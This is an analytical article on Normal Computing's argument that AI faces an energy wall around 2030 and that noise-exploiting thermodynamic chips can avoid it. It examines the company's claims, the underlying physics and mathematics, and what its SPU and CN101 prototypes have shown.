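# Normal Computing's argument about AI energy costs and the limits of digital computing

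## What Normal Computing says about AI's energy problem

Normal Computing is a New York start-up that sells software for designing computer chips and is also developing its own chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Former Google and Palantir engineers founded it in 2022. Co-founder Faris Sbahi is chief executive. Patrick Coles, the chief scientist, is a physicist who previously led a quantum-computing team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The two make most of the company's public case about energy. They argue that AI's demand for electricity will outgrow the supply around 2030, that conventional chips will not improve quickly enough to prevent this, and that chips that compute with physical noise offer a way to avoid the shortage.

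### Basic concepts

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, and researchers usually count it in arithmetic operations. Training builds a model from data, while inference is the use of the finished model to answer users. Most of this work now happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are general-purpose parallel processors. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one class of task.

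Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts, while energy is the total used over a period, measured in watt-hours. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh). Sbahi and Coles have used both power and energy figures. A site can run short of power at a given moment regardless of its yearly energy total.

Performance per watt is useful calculation per second for each watt, which is the same as calculation per joule. It fixes how much power AI needs:

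power needed = compute demanded per second ÷ performance per watt

If demand doubled in a year while chips became 40% more efficient, the power needed would still grow by about 43% (2 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.43). Sbahi uses the term "energy wall" for the point at which data centres can no longer get enough power for AI.

Ordinary digital chips suppress the random fluctuations of their components. Thermodynamic computers use those fluctuations, and the way a system relaxes after a disturbance, to calculate. Coles told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that the field is about designing computers that "exploit thermodynamics as a computational resource". One obvious use is running diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, video or other output in many small steps. Normal uses the broader term "physics-based ASIC" for a chip that uses a circuit's natural dynamics for part of the calculation and is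 designed without some of the usual requirements of digital chips.

The company has built two machines. The stochastic processing unit (SPU) consists of eight coupled analog circuits on a circuit board. CN101, its first silicon chip, reached tape-out in mid-2025. Tape-out is when engineers finish a design and send it for manufacture, before anyone has tested a chip.

### The argument from 2023 to 2026

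At first, Normal Computing's researchers cared at least as much about speed and reliability as about energy. In *Thermodynamic AI*, a blog post of February 2023, they complained of a mismatch between AI algorithms, which are full of randomness, and digital computers, which spend "a significant amount of energy" on keeping deterministic states. Diffusion models were slow to produce samples, and Bayesian neural networks were still a niche method. These networks have probability distributions instead of fixed weights, so they can be used to estimate the uncertainty of predictions. *Thermodynamic AI and the fluctuation frontier* (Coles, 2023) brought these methods and several others into one mathematical framework, so that a single kind of noisy hardware might speed up all of them.

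When Normal Computing unveiled the SPU in January 2024, it presented it mainly as a step towards AI that makes fewer things up. In support, it cited the energy use of GPUs and suggested that probabilistic methods might run thousands of times more efficiently on a thermodynamic computer. By October 2024 Sbahi was speaking of an "AI energy crisis" in an interview for *NextGen Tech* (2024), published by Celesta Capital, one of his investors. But he said the industry was struggling with it because of a "silicon complexity crisis", meaning that chips had become too complicated for the engineers available, which is the problem his company's software addresses.

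Normal Computing kept this emphasis in its March 2025 funding post. Sbahi, Martinez and Tan (2025), in *Normal Computing Corp*, announced that the company had raised $35 million and wrote of finding "drastically better chips" before the industry hits "Moore's Wall". They gave 2027 as the date for a thermodynamic product and promised "1000x more intelligence per unit", but didn't say what the unit was.

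*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche et al., July 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Seven of its fourteen authors were at Normal, including Sbahi and Coles. The paper describes three pressures on computing, including energy use and cost. It puts data-centre consumption at about 200 TWh in 2023, an average draw of some 23 GW, and cites a projection of 260 TWh by 2026, or about 6% of US electricity demand. That 30% rise over three years, roughly 9% a year, would strain a grid but is hardly a hard limit by itself. The paper also cites an estimate that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and warns that a few large companies and governments would end up controlling AI.

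The remaining pressure comes from the transistor. Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, about every two years for most of its history. This growth once came without extra heat because of Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. A transistor's switching power is roughly CV²f, where C is capacitance, V is voltage and f is switching frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of k, C and V each fall by a factor of k and f can rise by the same factor, so power per transistor falls by a factor of k². The same area holds k² times as many transistors, so the heat per square millimetre stays constant.

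This stopped working when designers could no longer lower the voltage as they shrank transistors, because transistors with very low thresholds leak current even when they are off. With V fixed, the same shrink multiplies the heat per unit area by k². Aifer and colleagues said this raised power density and limited clock speeds. They also described both laws as now reaching their limits, but Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Chips have kept gaining efficiency since then by other means, so the end of Dennard scaling does not show that digital hardware can no longer improve.

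When Normal Computing announced CN101's tape-out on 12 August 2025, Sbahi said AI capabilities were "approaching a flattening curve with today's energy budgets and architecture", even as developers planned to scale training runs "another 10,000x in the next 5 years". That is about 6.3-fold growth a year. He offered no data for the flattening. The training figure is also an odd one to cite for this product, since the company is designing its chips for inference.

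By March 2026, Normal Computing was emphasizing energy most. Normal Computing (2026) announced a $50 million funding round with a statement from Sbahi: "Datacenters are expected to hit an energy wall around 2030." He said finding more energy "is not a durable strategy". In a recorded interview with theCUBE the same month, he called energy the "number one constraint" and spoke of "a 49 gigawatt shortfall of power" in about two years. He didn't say who had made the forecast or which country it covered. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the 2030 date, because a 49 GW shortfall in 2028 would be more than twice the average draw that Aifer and colleagues gave for 2023 and would already count as an energy wall.

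In his 4 August essay *AI Inference Needs New Hardware*, Coles (2026) focused more on the fit between hardware and workload than on the grid. He borrowed an equation from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, in which revenue equals tokens per watt times available gigawatts. A token is a fragment of text or other output. If the available power is fixed, only greater efficiency can raise revenue. Coles used Sora, the video generator that OpenAI closed in March 2026, as a cautionary example. Forbes had estimated its inference costs at $15 million a day at their peak, against lifetime revenue of $2.1 million. Those figures show that Sora lost money, but not how much of the cost was electricity or how much a different chip would have saved. Coles attributed the waste to the overhead of making conventional hardware deterministic. He concluded that only engineering remained and said he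 was confident of delivering "in this decade".

### Four premises

Taken together, the statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. AI's demand for power will exceed what data centres can get, around 2030 or sooner.
2. Digital hardware cannot gain performance per watt fast enough to prevent this.
3. Much of the energy that digital chips use goes on enforcing digital behaviour, such as exact repeatability and a common clock.
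4. Physics-based chips can recover that energy for real AI workloads within this decade.

Normal's prediction of a power shortage can be judged separately from its proposed solution, thermodynamic hardware. Someone could accept that power will run short and still expect better GPUs, or some other new chip, to help more. Even if the shortage is overblown, the hardware could still sell if it works, because cheaper inference is worth having when electricity is plentiful.

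The last premise is the riskiest for the company. Aifer and colleagues acknowledged one obstacle, Amdahl's law. If a special chip can take over a fraction *x* of a program's running time, the whole program speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *x*), and a similar limit applies to energy. At *x* = 0.9, the limit is tenfold. The thousandfold gain that Normal has often advertised would need *x* = 0.999, leaving almost nothing for conventional processors.

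The premise also includes a deadline, and the company's schedule has slipped. In August 2025 Normal planned to release CN301, a chip for advanced video diffusion, in late 2027 or early 2028. By May 2026 its product page, *Normal ASICs*, listed 2029 for video generation on UCF-101, a research collection of short clips of human activities. Reaching that milestone would still leave Normal some way from a chip that data centres can buy in quantity, with a year left before the wall.

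### From diffusion models to language models

The chips' intended workload has also changed. In August 2023, Normal Computing researchers proposed the first theoretical speed-ups for thermodynamic computing, in linear algebra. CN101 targeted similar problems, namely solving large systems of equations, as well as random sampling. Later chips were to run diffusion models. In March 2026, Sbahi told theCUBE that the hardware effort was starting with image and video generation, and he already described processing inside the memory as one of two key parts of the approach. Five months later, Coles wrote, "Our current focus is LLM inference," which means running large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT.

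Diffusion models and language models pose different engineering problems. A diffusion model's governing equation contains a noise term, which a noisy chip could in principle supply without computing it. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory, together with a cache that grows with the length of the text. The work is memory-bound, meaning that moving data limits it more than arithmetic does. Coles pointed out that language models also involve randomness, because they draw each token from a probability distribution, but that draw is a tiny part of the work. A chip that only tolerated noise would therefore leave most of the energy use unchanged.

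Normal proposes running the heaviest operations in the memory itself, so that the weights don't have to move. Engineers have long pursued this approach, but Coles said noise has been the obstacle, because analog calculation in a memory array degrades ordinary numerical results. He proposed using that noise as the computational resource. He could point to the term in the diffusion equation that absorbs the noise, but he gave no equivalent for language models in the essay.

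The change is only partial. Aifer and colleagues put the separation of memory from calculation first in their list of digital conventions that a physics-based chip might drop. If premise 3 covers that separation, it can also apply to language models. It then becomes largely a claim about the energy used to move data, which chip designers of every school are trying to reduce.

Coles said that Normal had aimed at diffusion models from the beginning, but the February 2023 post mentions them alongside Bayesian inference and simulated annealing. Since then the company has kept the same physical idea, using noise as a resource, while changing its leading application several times. The changes could be a sensible response to the market, as Coles cited a Deloitte projection that inference would make up two thirds of AI compute in 2026, up from one third in 2023. But they still look rather like what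 he criticised in quantum computing, which he said started with a piece of hardware and then looked for algorithms to suit it.

Normal Computing has also changed the gain it promises. It earlier promised energy savings of up to 1,000-fold. On its home page, in a version from August 2026 or later, it gave its goal as a 10- to 100-fold gain in AI inference "per dollar, per watt", starting with language models that work over very long texts, and offered reference systems for pilot projects. The newer goal is considerably easier for the hardware to meet, but the change is not simply a cut by a factor of ten or more, because the two goals use different measures.

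### The commercial interest

Normal had raised more than $85 million by March 2026. Samsung's Catalyst Fund led the latest round, which included Micron's venture arm. Samsung and Micron are two of the world's largest memory makers and would stand to gain if calculation moved into memory. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also supports the chip work with public money. Suraj Bramhavar, who directs ARIA's programme, co-wrote the July 2025 paper, though its authors stated that they were not speaking for their employers. In *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), ARIA praised the project but said it was "unclear how far this approach can scale".

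The company's announcement of the $50 million round had the "AI hardware energy crisis" in its headline. Goldman (2026), in *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst*, reported for Fortune that the money would mainly go to scaling the software business, with energy-efficient chips as the long-term goal. Sbahi emphasized the hardware more when he spoke to theCUBE, calling CN101 "a huge impetus for this round" and saying further tape-outs would come next.

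Sbahi told Goldman that more than half of the ten largest semiconductor companies by revenue were already using the software. The energy argument helps to sell it even if no thermodynamic chip ever reaches a data centre, because Sbahi proposes dealing with a limited power supply by making a separate custom chip for nearly every workload. That would require thousands more chip designs than the industry produces now, and Normal sells the tools for making them.

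## The theoretical case that digital chips waste energy

### Four idealisations and three costs

Premise 3 is about where the energy goes inside a chip. Aifer and colleagues based it on four approximations that engineers use to design digital circuits. The first is statelessness, which means that a component outside the memory should respond only to its present inputs. For example, a NOT gate turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and its output should not depend on earlier signals. The second is that signals should travel in one direction, so that nothing at the gate's output disturbs its input. The third is determinism, which means that the same inputs and starting conditions always produce the same result. The fourth is synchronisation, which means that a central clock keeps the parts of the chip in step.

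No real circuit behaves exactly like this. Components keep traces of earlier signals, affect the parts that drive them and fluctuate with heat. Designers use energy, time or extra parts to get close to the ideal, and they need more as they get closer. For example, halving the voltage would save three quarters of the switching energy, but the signal would be closer to the noise and the gate would make more mistakes. That could be a good trade for a task that tolerates mistakes. Physics can also replace some of the logic. Multiplying two numbers takes tens to hundreds of transistors on a digital chip, while the current through a resistor is already the product of a voltage and a conductance.

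Aifer and colleagues offered this as intuition and said the gain was hard to quantify. They pointed out that simulating the electrical behaviour of one NOT gate can take millions of arithmetic operations per clock cycle, so the gate physically does far more than its one logical operation. But they conceded that this doesn't make the extra activity useful for any other calculation.

Digital chips could in principle use less energy. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory in California, says that even the smallest transistors and gates operate at energies thousands of times larger than thermal noise. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues, 2026), which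 Coles co-wrote, lists several causes of the gap: precise timing, voltage switching, leakage and the movement of data. Only part of the gap comes from computing digitally, because a noisy chip can also leak current and must also move data.

In his August 2026 essay, Coles listed three ways that determinism makes digital chips use more energy. A chip uses energy to suppress physical noise, then uses more to generate artificial randomness in software for algorithms that need it. It also uses energy and time to synchronize its operations, which a probabilistic algorithm may not require. The energy used for artificial randomness is negligible for a program that uses hardly any random numbers, and Coles gave no figures for the other two uses.

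### Why diffusion models are the best case

A voltage in a noisy circuit can follow what physicists call the overdamped Langevin equation:

d*x* = −*μ*∇*V*(*x*) d*t* + √(2*μkT*) d*W*

Here *V* is the circuit's energy, *μ* sets how quickly the circuit responds, and d*W* is random noise. The first term pushes the voltage towards lower energy, and the second randomly perturbs it. A diffusion model can generate an image with an equation of the same form, but with a neural network computing the push at every step. A GPU also has to generate the noise in software, while a noisy chip could get it from its own components.

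This is a real match between algorithm and hardware, but it covers a part of the computation that uses little energy. A digital sampler draws roughly one random number per image value at each step, while the neural network may perform billions of operations in the same step. Some popular samplers leave out the noise term and use random numbers only for the starting image. To save a large amount of energy, the chip must therefore also calculate the push efficiently.

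Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Berkeley Lab, has simulated one way of doing that. In *Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025), he replaced the neural network with the couplings of a noisy circuit and trained the circuit to reverse the gradual corruption of an image. The simulated circuit had 784 units for displaying an image and 512 hidden units. After training on three handwritten digits, it turned noise into varied, mostly digit-like shapes, though some were hard to interpret and the "1" came out inverted.

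### Inverting a matrix with noise

The company's best-developed theory concerns linear algebra. *Thermodynamic Linear Algebra* (Aifer, Donatella and colleagues, 2023) showed how a noisy circuit can solve linear equations and invert matrices by settling into thermal equilibrium.

Take two coupled voltages, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the matrix A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. An engineer sets the couplings so that the circuit's energy is

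½*x*ᵀA*x* = *x*₁² + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²

At thermal equilibrium, the probability of finding the circuit in any state is proportional to exp(−energy/*kT*). Since the energy is quadratic, the result is a two-dimensional bell curve centred on zero, and its covariance matrix is *kT* times the inverse of A. In units where *kT* = 1, that is

A⁻¹ = (1/3) [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]

So each voltage has a variance of 2/3, and the covariance between them is −1/3. The covariance is negative because the *x*₁*x*₂ term raises the energy when the voltages have the same sign, so they tend to fluctuate in opposite directions. The engineer reads off the inverse by recording the voltages for a while and averaging *x*₁², *x*₂² and *x*₁*x*₂. Adding a constant force *b* moves the average voltages to A⁻¹*b*, which solves A*x* = *b*.

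The averaging is slow. With *N* independent samples, the typical relative error in an estimated variance is √(2/*N*), which is about 14% for 100 samples. Reducing the error to 1% takes 20,000 samples, and each further decimal digit takes 100 times as many. If the circuit needs a microsecond between independent samples, the 1% answer takes about 20 milliseconds, while a digital processor can invert a matrix this small exactly in a handful of operations. The method could only be worthwhile for large matrices and for users who can accept rough answers.

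### The predicted advantage and its assumptions

For large matrices, the 2023 paper gave these growth rates for running time, leaving out constant factors:

| Problem | Best digital method | Thermodynamic method |
|---|---|---|
| Solve A*x* = *b* | the smaller of *d*^2.3 and *d*²√*κ* | *dκ*²/*ε*² |
| Invert A | *d*^2.3 | *d*²*κ*/*ε*² |

Here *d* is the number of variables and *ε* is the permitted error. The condition number *κ* is the ratio of the matrix's largest to smallest eigenvalue, and a high value makes the problem harder. If *κ* and *ε* stay fixed, the advantage in solving equations grows in proportion to *d*. For inversion, the advantage grows in proportion to *d* over ordinary digital methods, which take *d*³ steps, but only as about *d*^0.3 over the fastest method in the table.

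The other factors can be large. With *κ* = 100 and a 1% error, *κ*²/*ε*² is 100 million, compared with 10 for √*κ* in the digital column. Engineers can shorten the wait by strengthening the signals relative to the noise, but that takes energy, so the theoretical limit applies to the product of energy and time.

Aifer and colleagues assumed that the circuit starts in equilibrium and follows the Langevin equations, and that engineers can set its energy function instantly and exactly. They simulated the whole procedure, including digital-analog conversion but not analog errors, and compared it with methods running on an Nvidia GPU. An exact digital method did better at *d* = 100. At *d* = 1,000 and 5,000, the thermodynamic method was competitive, particularly for quick approximate answers, although a standard iterative method eventually became more accurate.

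In every case, a digital step that translated the matrix into circuit settings took most of the running time. This step takes about *d*² operations, so the total time for a new matrix grows at least as fast as *d*², however quickly the circuit settles. This would matter less if the same matrix were reused for many calculations, as a trained model's weights are.

The circuit also has to grow with the number of variables, *d*. In *Full Steam Ahead*, a blog post about the 2023 paper, Normal Computing attributed the speed-up to hardware that in effect multiplies a matrix by a vector in constant time. That hardware needs *d* cells and *d*² connections, or a million connections for 1,000 variables. A digital chip with a million multipliers working at once would also be very fast, so the company compared energy multiplied by time. It said this product grows in proportion to *d* for its method and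 at least *d*² for every digital method it knew of. But the formula includes only the energy needed to set up the oscillators and leaves out the converters and other electronics around them.

In January 2026, Rolandi and colleagues wrote that a theory of the resources that thermodynamic computations require was "still lacking". They proved that a more accurate answer must take more time or waste more energy. The most efficient way to drive the circuit requires knowing the answer in advance, so they designed a nearly optimal method that doesn't.

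They also found that the wasted energy rises in proportion to temperature. This matters because natural noise is very weak in ordinary components, about two microvolts on a one-nanofarad capacitor, the size assumed in the 2023 simulations. According to *Digitally Optimized Initializations for Fast Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), the existing hardware uses injected noise, whose strength sets an effective temperature. Injecting noise makes the fluctuations easier to measure, but it moves the circuit away from the tiny energies that make the theory attractive.

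### From one operation to a whole program

Aifer and colleagues proposed a simple measure of success in their 2025 paper:

energy ratio = energy on the best digital hardware ÷ energy on the new chip

A ratio above one means the new chip uses less energy. Since a chip can often save energy by running slowly, they suggested a stricter test that would also require the new chip to be faster.

For a complete program, Amdahl's law applies again. If an operation accounts for a share *f* of the energy and the new chip cuts that part *R*-fold, then

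total gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*R*)

With *f* = 0.9 and *R* = 1,000, the total gain is about 9.9. A chip with *R* = 10 would already give 5.3. Raising *f* to 0.99 while keeping *R* at 1,000 would give 91, so the share of the work that the chip can take over matters more than further gains on the same operation. The formula also leaves out the energy used to pass data between chips. If that were 5% of the original energy, the total gain would fall from 9.9 to 6.6.

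The paper responds that *f* isn't fixed. Researchers have spent years adapting AI algorithms to GPUs. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, suit GPUs because they consist largely of matrix multiplications that can run in parallel. Researchers could similarly adapt algorithms to physics-based chips, for instance by using a smaller neural network and letting a physical system evolve for longer.

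That is reasonable, but Aifer and colleagues' way of scoring it is too generous. They would compare the energy each version of an algorithm uses on the two machines and take the highest ratio, but the fair comparison is between the best version for each machine. Suppose a redesigned version uses 100 joules on a GPU and one joule on the new chip, while the original uses two joules on the GPU. The score would be 100, but a customer would save only half the energy.

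Redesign also fits poorly with Normal's pitch. Coles criticised some rival approaches for making users train new models and wrote, "We build for the models people already run." The more strictly the company keeps to existing models, the less freedom it has to raise *f*.

### The memory objection

Language models are the hardest test for premise 3, because fetching weights from memory limits decoding, the stage at which a model writes its answer. An eight-billion-parameter model with two bytes per weight occupies 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 GPU can read at most 3,350 gigabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, even if the arithmetic takes no time. Serving many users together lets them share each read of the weights. But each user's text has its own cache, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the work on these caches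 as limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

Ma and Patterson (2026) called decoding inherently memory-bound in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. The two work at Google, which designs its own AI chips. They reported that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Of the trends they listed, only diffusion adds demand for arithmetic alone, which they considered "relatively easy to deliver". Diffusion, the workload that best suits Normal's noise, is therefore also one that conventional chipmakers find easier to serve. That arithmetic can still use a lot of energy, so a more efficient diffusion chip could be valuable.

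For language models, the objection applies to energy as well as speed. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) concludes that in decoding, a watt used for memory bandwidth yields more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic. If producing random numbers took 1% of the energy, eliminating that energy use would improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.01.

Memory bandwidth isn't the only limit either. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests in which an H100 serving one user at a time reached only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth, while Nvidia's much slower L4 reached about 81%. Faster memory alone may therefore improve performance less than its specifications suggest, but this doesn't strengthen the case for generating randomness with less energy.

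In reply, Coles proposes doing noisy analog calculation inside the memory. In a typical analog array, each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance. The inputs arrive as voltages, each cell's current is its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along a shared wire. The weights stay in place, which directly addresses the objection.

Noise has been the difficulty with analog computing. A digital gate restores each signal to a 0 or 1, but an analog array has no equally simple correction, so errors can build up from one layer to the next. Averaging repeated runs helps, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. Coles wants to use the noise as a resource, but a matrix product inside a language model has one right answer, so the most a chip can do there is tolerate the noise.

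Neural networks can tolerate a lot of imprecision. Aifer and colleagues noted that some work well with weights of only one bit. Whitelam (2026), in *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, simulated a noisy circuit that recognised handwritten digits with 97.25% accuracy from a single run per image, slightly below the 97.70% it scored without noise. But the circuit had only 74 units, so it is a poor guide to how errors would build up in a large language model.

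Processing in memory has drawbacks even when the calculation is digital. Ma and Patterson estimated that it offers five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt, but they found it hard to use in software for data-centre language models. Programmers have to split a model into pieces of about 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. Ma and Patterson preferred to put processors on separate chips right beside the memory, which they estimated would give two to five times the usual figure. Normal's design has to beat that option as well as today's GPUs.

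### Whitelam's estimates of the possible savings

Whitelam has published some of the largest estimates of the energy thermodynamic computing might save. He doesn't work for Normal, although its circuits inspired his designs. In *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025), he compared the energy needed to recognise a handwritten digit in two ways. A small digital neural network needs 26,432 multiply-and-add operations, which use roughly 5 × 10¹² *kT* in total at about one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each. For a thermodynamic circuit, he added up the energy of the inputs, the couplings and the heat released, and got about 10⁵ *kT*, less than a ten-millionth of the digital figure.

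The comparison sets a practical figure for digital arithmetic against an idealised one for the physics, which leaves out the electronics that would load the image and measure the result. If loading each of the 784 pixels and reading each of the ten outputs also used one picojoule, the thermodynamic computer would use about 794 picojoules, and its advantage would shrink from a factor of more than ten million to about 33. Larger networks do more computation per input, so this overhead would matter less for them.

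The digital network was also more accurate, scoring 97.3% compared with 91.7% for the simulated circuit in a single run, though Whitelam's 2026 version has since closed that gap. The energy estimate excludes training, which took place on ordinary computers. An earlier training method took 96 GPUs and more than a trillion simulated runs, according to Berkeley Lab, but the newer one needs fewer than a million runs.

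Running faster also uses more energy. Whitelam found that his simulated circuit could come within about 40% of a thermodynamic limit on efficiency if its couplings switched on gradually, which made it slower. It could instead run eight times faster with the same accuracy, but would release eight times as much heat per image and draw 64 times the power.

Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* reported a rough estimate, also based on a simulation, that a thermodynamic computer would generate images with 100 billion times less heat than a digital neural network. In TechRadar's *Could thermodynamic computing unlock the true possibilities of AI*, Whitelam said nobody yet knew how to design one that generates images as well as OpenAI's DALL-E. Berkeley Lab is seeking a patent on Whitelam's training method, which it rates at technology readiness level 1, the lowest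 of nine.

Whitelam told Quanta Magazine that the designs so far were only as capable as small neural networks from around 1990. He thought larger circuits and more training should improve them, but said this "remains to be seen". David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, was more cautious than Coles about the schedule. He said in Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool* that the technology would probably take decades to reach its full potential.

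## What the company's prototypes have shown

Both of Normal's devices have worked, but only on problems that an ordinary laptop could handle easily. The company has not announced any measured test in which either device used less energy than a GPU.

### The eight-cell prototype

The SPU solved very small problems of the kind the 2023 theory described. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023; published in Nature Communications in 2025) describes the board. It has eight cells, each with an inductor, a bank of capacitors and a source of noisy current. A capacitor and a transformer link each pair of cells, making 28 links. A digital controller loads a matrix by opening and closing switches. Each cell's capacitance has four possible values, and each link can be positive, negative or off, so the board can represent only matrices whose entries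 come from a short list of values.

The team used the board to draw samples from eight-dimensional bell curves and to invert matrices. For an 8×8 matrix, they took 12,000 samples of the voltages on each of three nominally identical boards and calculated the inverse from the covariances. The three boards gave similar answers. The error fell as the samples accumulated but didn't reach zero, probably because the capacitors differed slightly from their nominal values, which more sampling can't correct.

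The board takes 12 million samples a second, so collecting 12,000 takes a millisecond. A laptop can invert an 8×8 matrix digitally in about a microsecond, using roughly a thousand arithmetic operations. The experiment showed that the method works on real hardware, which was the team's goal, rather than speed.

They also tested the board on two machine learning tasks. In the first, the board did the matrix inversion needed to fit a curve to eight noisy points from a sine wave. The fitted curve was "starting to look somewhat sinusoidal", and the true curve mostly lay within the estimated error. In the second, the board supplied random samples for estimating how certain a neural network was about its classifications. The estimates agreed fairly well with those from a digital method.

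### The projected advantage over a GPU

Melanson and colleagues ran an Nvidia A6000 GPU and compared it with a mathematical model of an SPU much larger than the board. They didn't measure the board's own energy use against the GPU's. In the comparison, each system drew 10,000 samples from a bell curve in *d* dimensions. The modelled SPU became faster than the GPU at about *d* = 3,000 and was about ten times faster at *d* = 10,000. It used less energy at every size, and about a tenth as much at *d* = 10,000.

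That machine would be very different from the prototype. Connecting each of 3,000 cells to all the others takes about 4.5 million links. The model also assumes components with 16 bits of precision, or 65,536 levels, while the prototype's cells have four. It assumes 0.005 milliwatts per cell, mainly for the converters that digitise the voltages, so 10,000 cells would draw only 50 milliwatts, compared with up to 300 watts for an A6000 GPU. If the saving is still only about tenfold, the digital steps around the circuit probably use most of the energy in the model.

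The prototype's noise was also digital. It came from a field-programmable gate array, a reconfigurable digital chip, running a linear-feedback shift register. This is a row of bits that shifts one place at each tick, while a few of the old bits determine the new one. The output looks random, but anyone who knows the starting bits can predict it completely, and a 16-bit register repeats after at most 65,535 steps. The first thermodynamic computer therefore depended on artificial randomness, which Coles counts among the drawbacks of digital computing.

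Quanta Magazine cited the energy used to inject this noise as one reason the prototype doesn't demonstrate the promised savings. Coles replied that the computation itself runs "for free" once noise drives it. He has a point, since the circuit turns independent noise into correlated voltages without arithmetic. But the noise source has to run the whole time the circuit is sampling, and the converters have to read every sample. A later chip could amplify its own thermal noise, but the amplifiers would need power too.

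### Why CN101 is digital

*Scaling Thermodynamic Compute* (Belateche, 2025), by Normal's silicon engineering lead, explains why the company moved away from an all-analog design. The SPU could sample only from bell curves, and engineers couldn't reconfigure it for more general problems. Stray electrical effects and mismatched components also cause problems in large analog arrays. CN101 therefore stores its variables as 32-bit numbers in digital registers. Belateche describes four tiles connected by a network, with 64 variables each, or 256 in total. The tiles run on independent local clocks, so they don't all have to wait for the same signal.

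Belateche called CN101 a test chip with fairly slow external connections. Normal Computing dates its tape-out to June 2025, while Coles puts it in July. ARIA said the first test, in August 2025, was a success.

Citing a paper by Normal's team, University of Southern California engineers Mehdi Kamal and Massoud Pedram write in *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) that the CN101 chip uses stochastic computing. This old technique represents a number by the share of ones in a stream of random bits. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.6 then takes a single AND gate, which outputs a 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the two streams are independent, about 30% of the output bits are ones.

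This uses far fewer transistors than a conventional multiplier, but the chip has to count many bits to get an accurate answer. After *T* independent bits, the typical error in the estimate of a number *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*). For *p* = 0.3, that is about 0.046 after 100 bits and 0.0046 after 10,000. CN101 therefore needs the same slow averaging as the analog circuit.

### The lattice random walk

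Normal also needed a way to run the Langevin equation on such a chip. An ordinary simulation moves forward in short steps of length Δ*t*. At each step it adds the push, *f*, multiplied by Δ*t*, plus a random number from a bell curve. *Lattice Random Walk Discretisations of Stochastic Differential Equations* (Duffield, Aifer and colleagues, 2025) replaces this update with a coin toss that moves the value up or down by a fixed amount. In another version, the value can also stay where it is.

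In a simple form of the method, the fixed amount is *δ* = *σ*√Δ*t*, where *σ* is the strength of the noise, and the probability of moving up is

*p* = ½(1 + *f*Δ*t*/*δ*)

With *σ* = 1, Δ*t* = 0.01 and *f* = −2, the value moves by 0.1 at each step and has a 40% chance of going up. Its average movement is 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.02, which is exactly *f*Δ*t*. The variance is 0.0096, close to the correct value of 0.01.

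Duffield and colleagues proved that the distribution of results converges to the correct one as the steps get shorter. The chip needs only one or two random bits per step, without a bell-curve generator or floating-point arithmetic, and the method tolerates rounding errors well. But the chip still has to compute *f* to set the odds, and that is the part of a diffusion model that takes the most computation.

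### Where CN101 gets its random bits

Kamal and Pedram say that every neuron on CN101 has its own 65-bit linear-feedback shift register, a longer version of the kind of generator that supplied the SPU's noise. When Normal Computing announced the tape-out, it quoted Belateche as saying the chip "leverages randomness, metastability, and noise". A metastable circuit hovers between 0 and 1 before settling unpredictably, so metastability could supply some physical randomness. But the generators Kamal and Pedram describe are fully digital.

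CN101 therefore avoids little of the overhead that Coles attributes to determinism. Its transistors still suppress physical noise to hold clear zeros and ones. The chip still generates artificial randomness, although its shift register does this much more efficiently than software on a GPU. It also still relies on clocks, although making them local should reduce the overhead of synchronisation. Marc Bright, who leads Normal's silicon team, told ARIA that the approach "works with a modelling of the noise in silicon chips", which describes CN101 accurately. The chip can show that algorithms designed for noisy hardware work, but not how much energy natural noise would save.

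### Generating images

Coles announced CN101's main results in August 2026. A single chip used a conditional variational autoencoder to generate handwritten digits like those in MNIST, a standard test set. This network turns random numbers and a label, such as "7", into an image in one pass. Six chips working together then generated colour pictures like those in CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories such as cats and trucks.

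The team presented the work as a poster at Hot Chips (2026), an annual conference on chip design. All fourteen authors were from Normal. Quanta had reported in July that other experts had not yet assessed the chip.

For CIFAR-10, Coles reported a pixel error near 0.06 compared with an ordinary floating-point calculation, but he didn't give the scale. The error would be about 15 of the usual 255 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Either would be a fairly close match. The error doesn't measure image quality, because the chip could closely match a calculation that itself produces a poor image.

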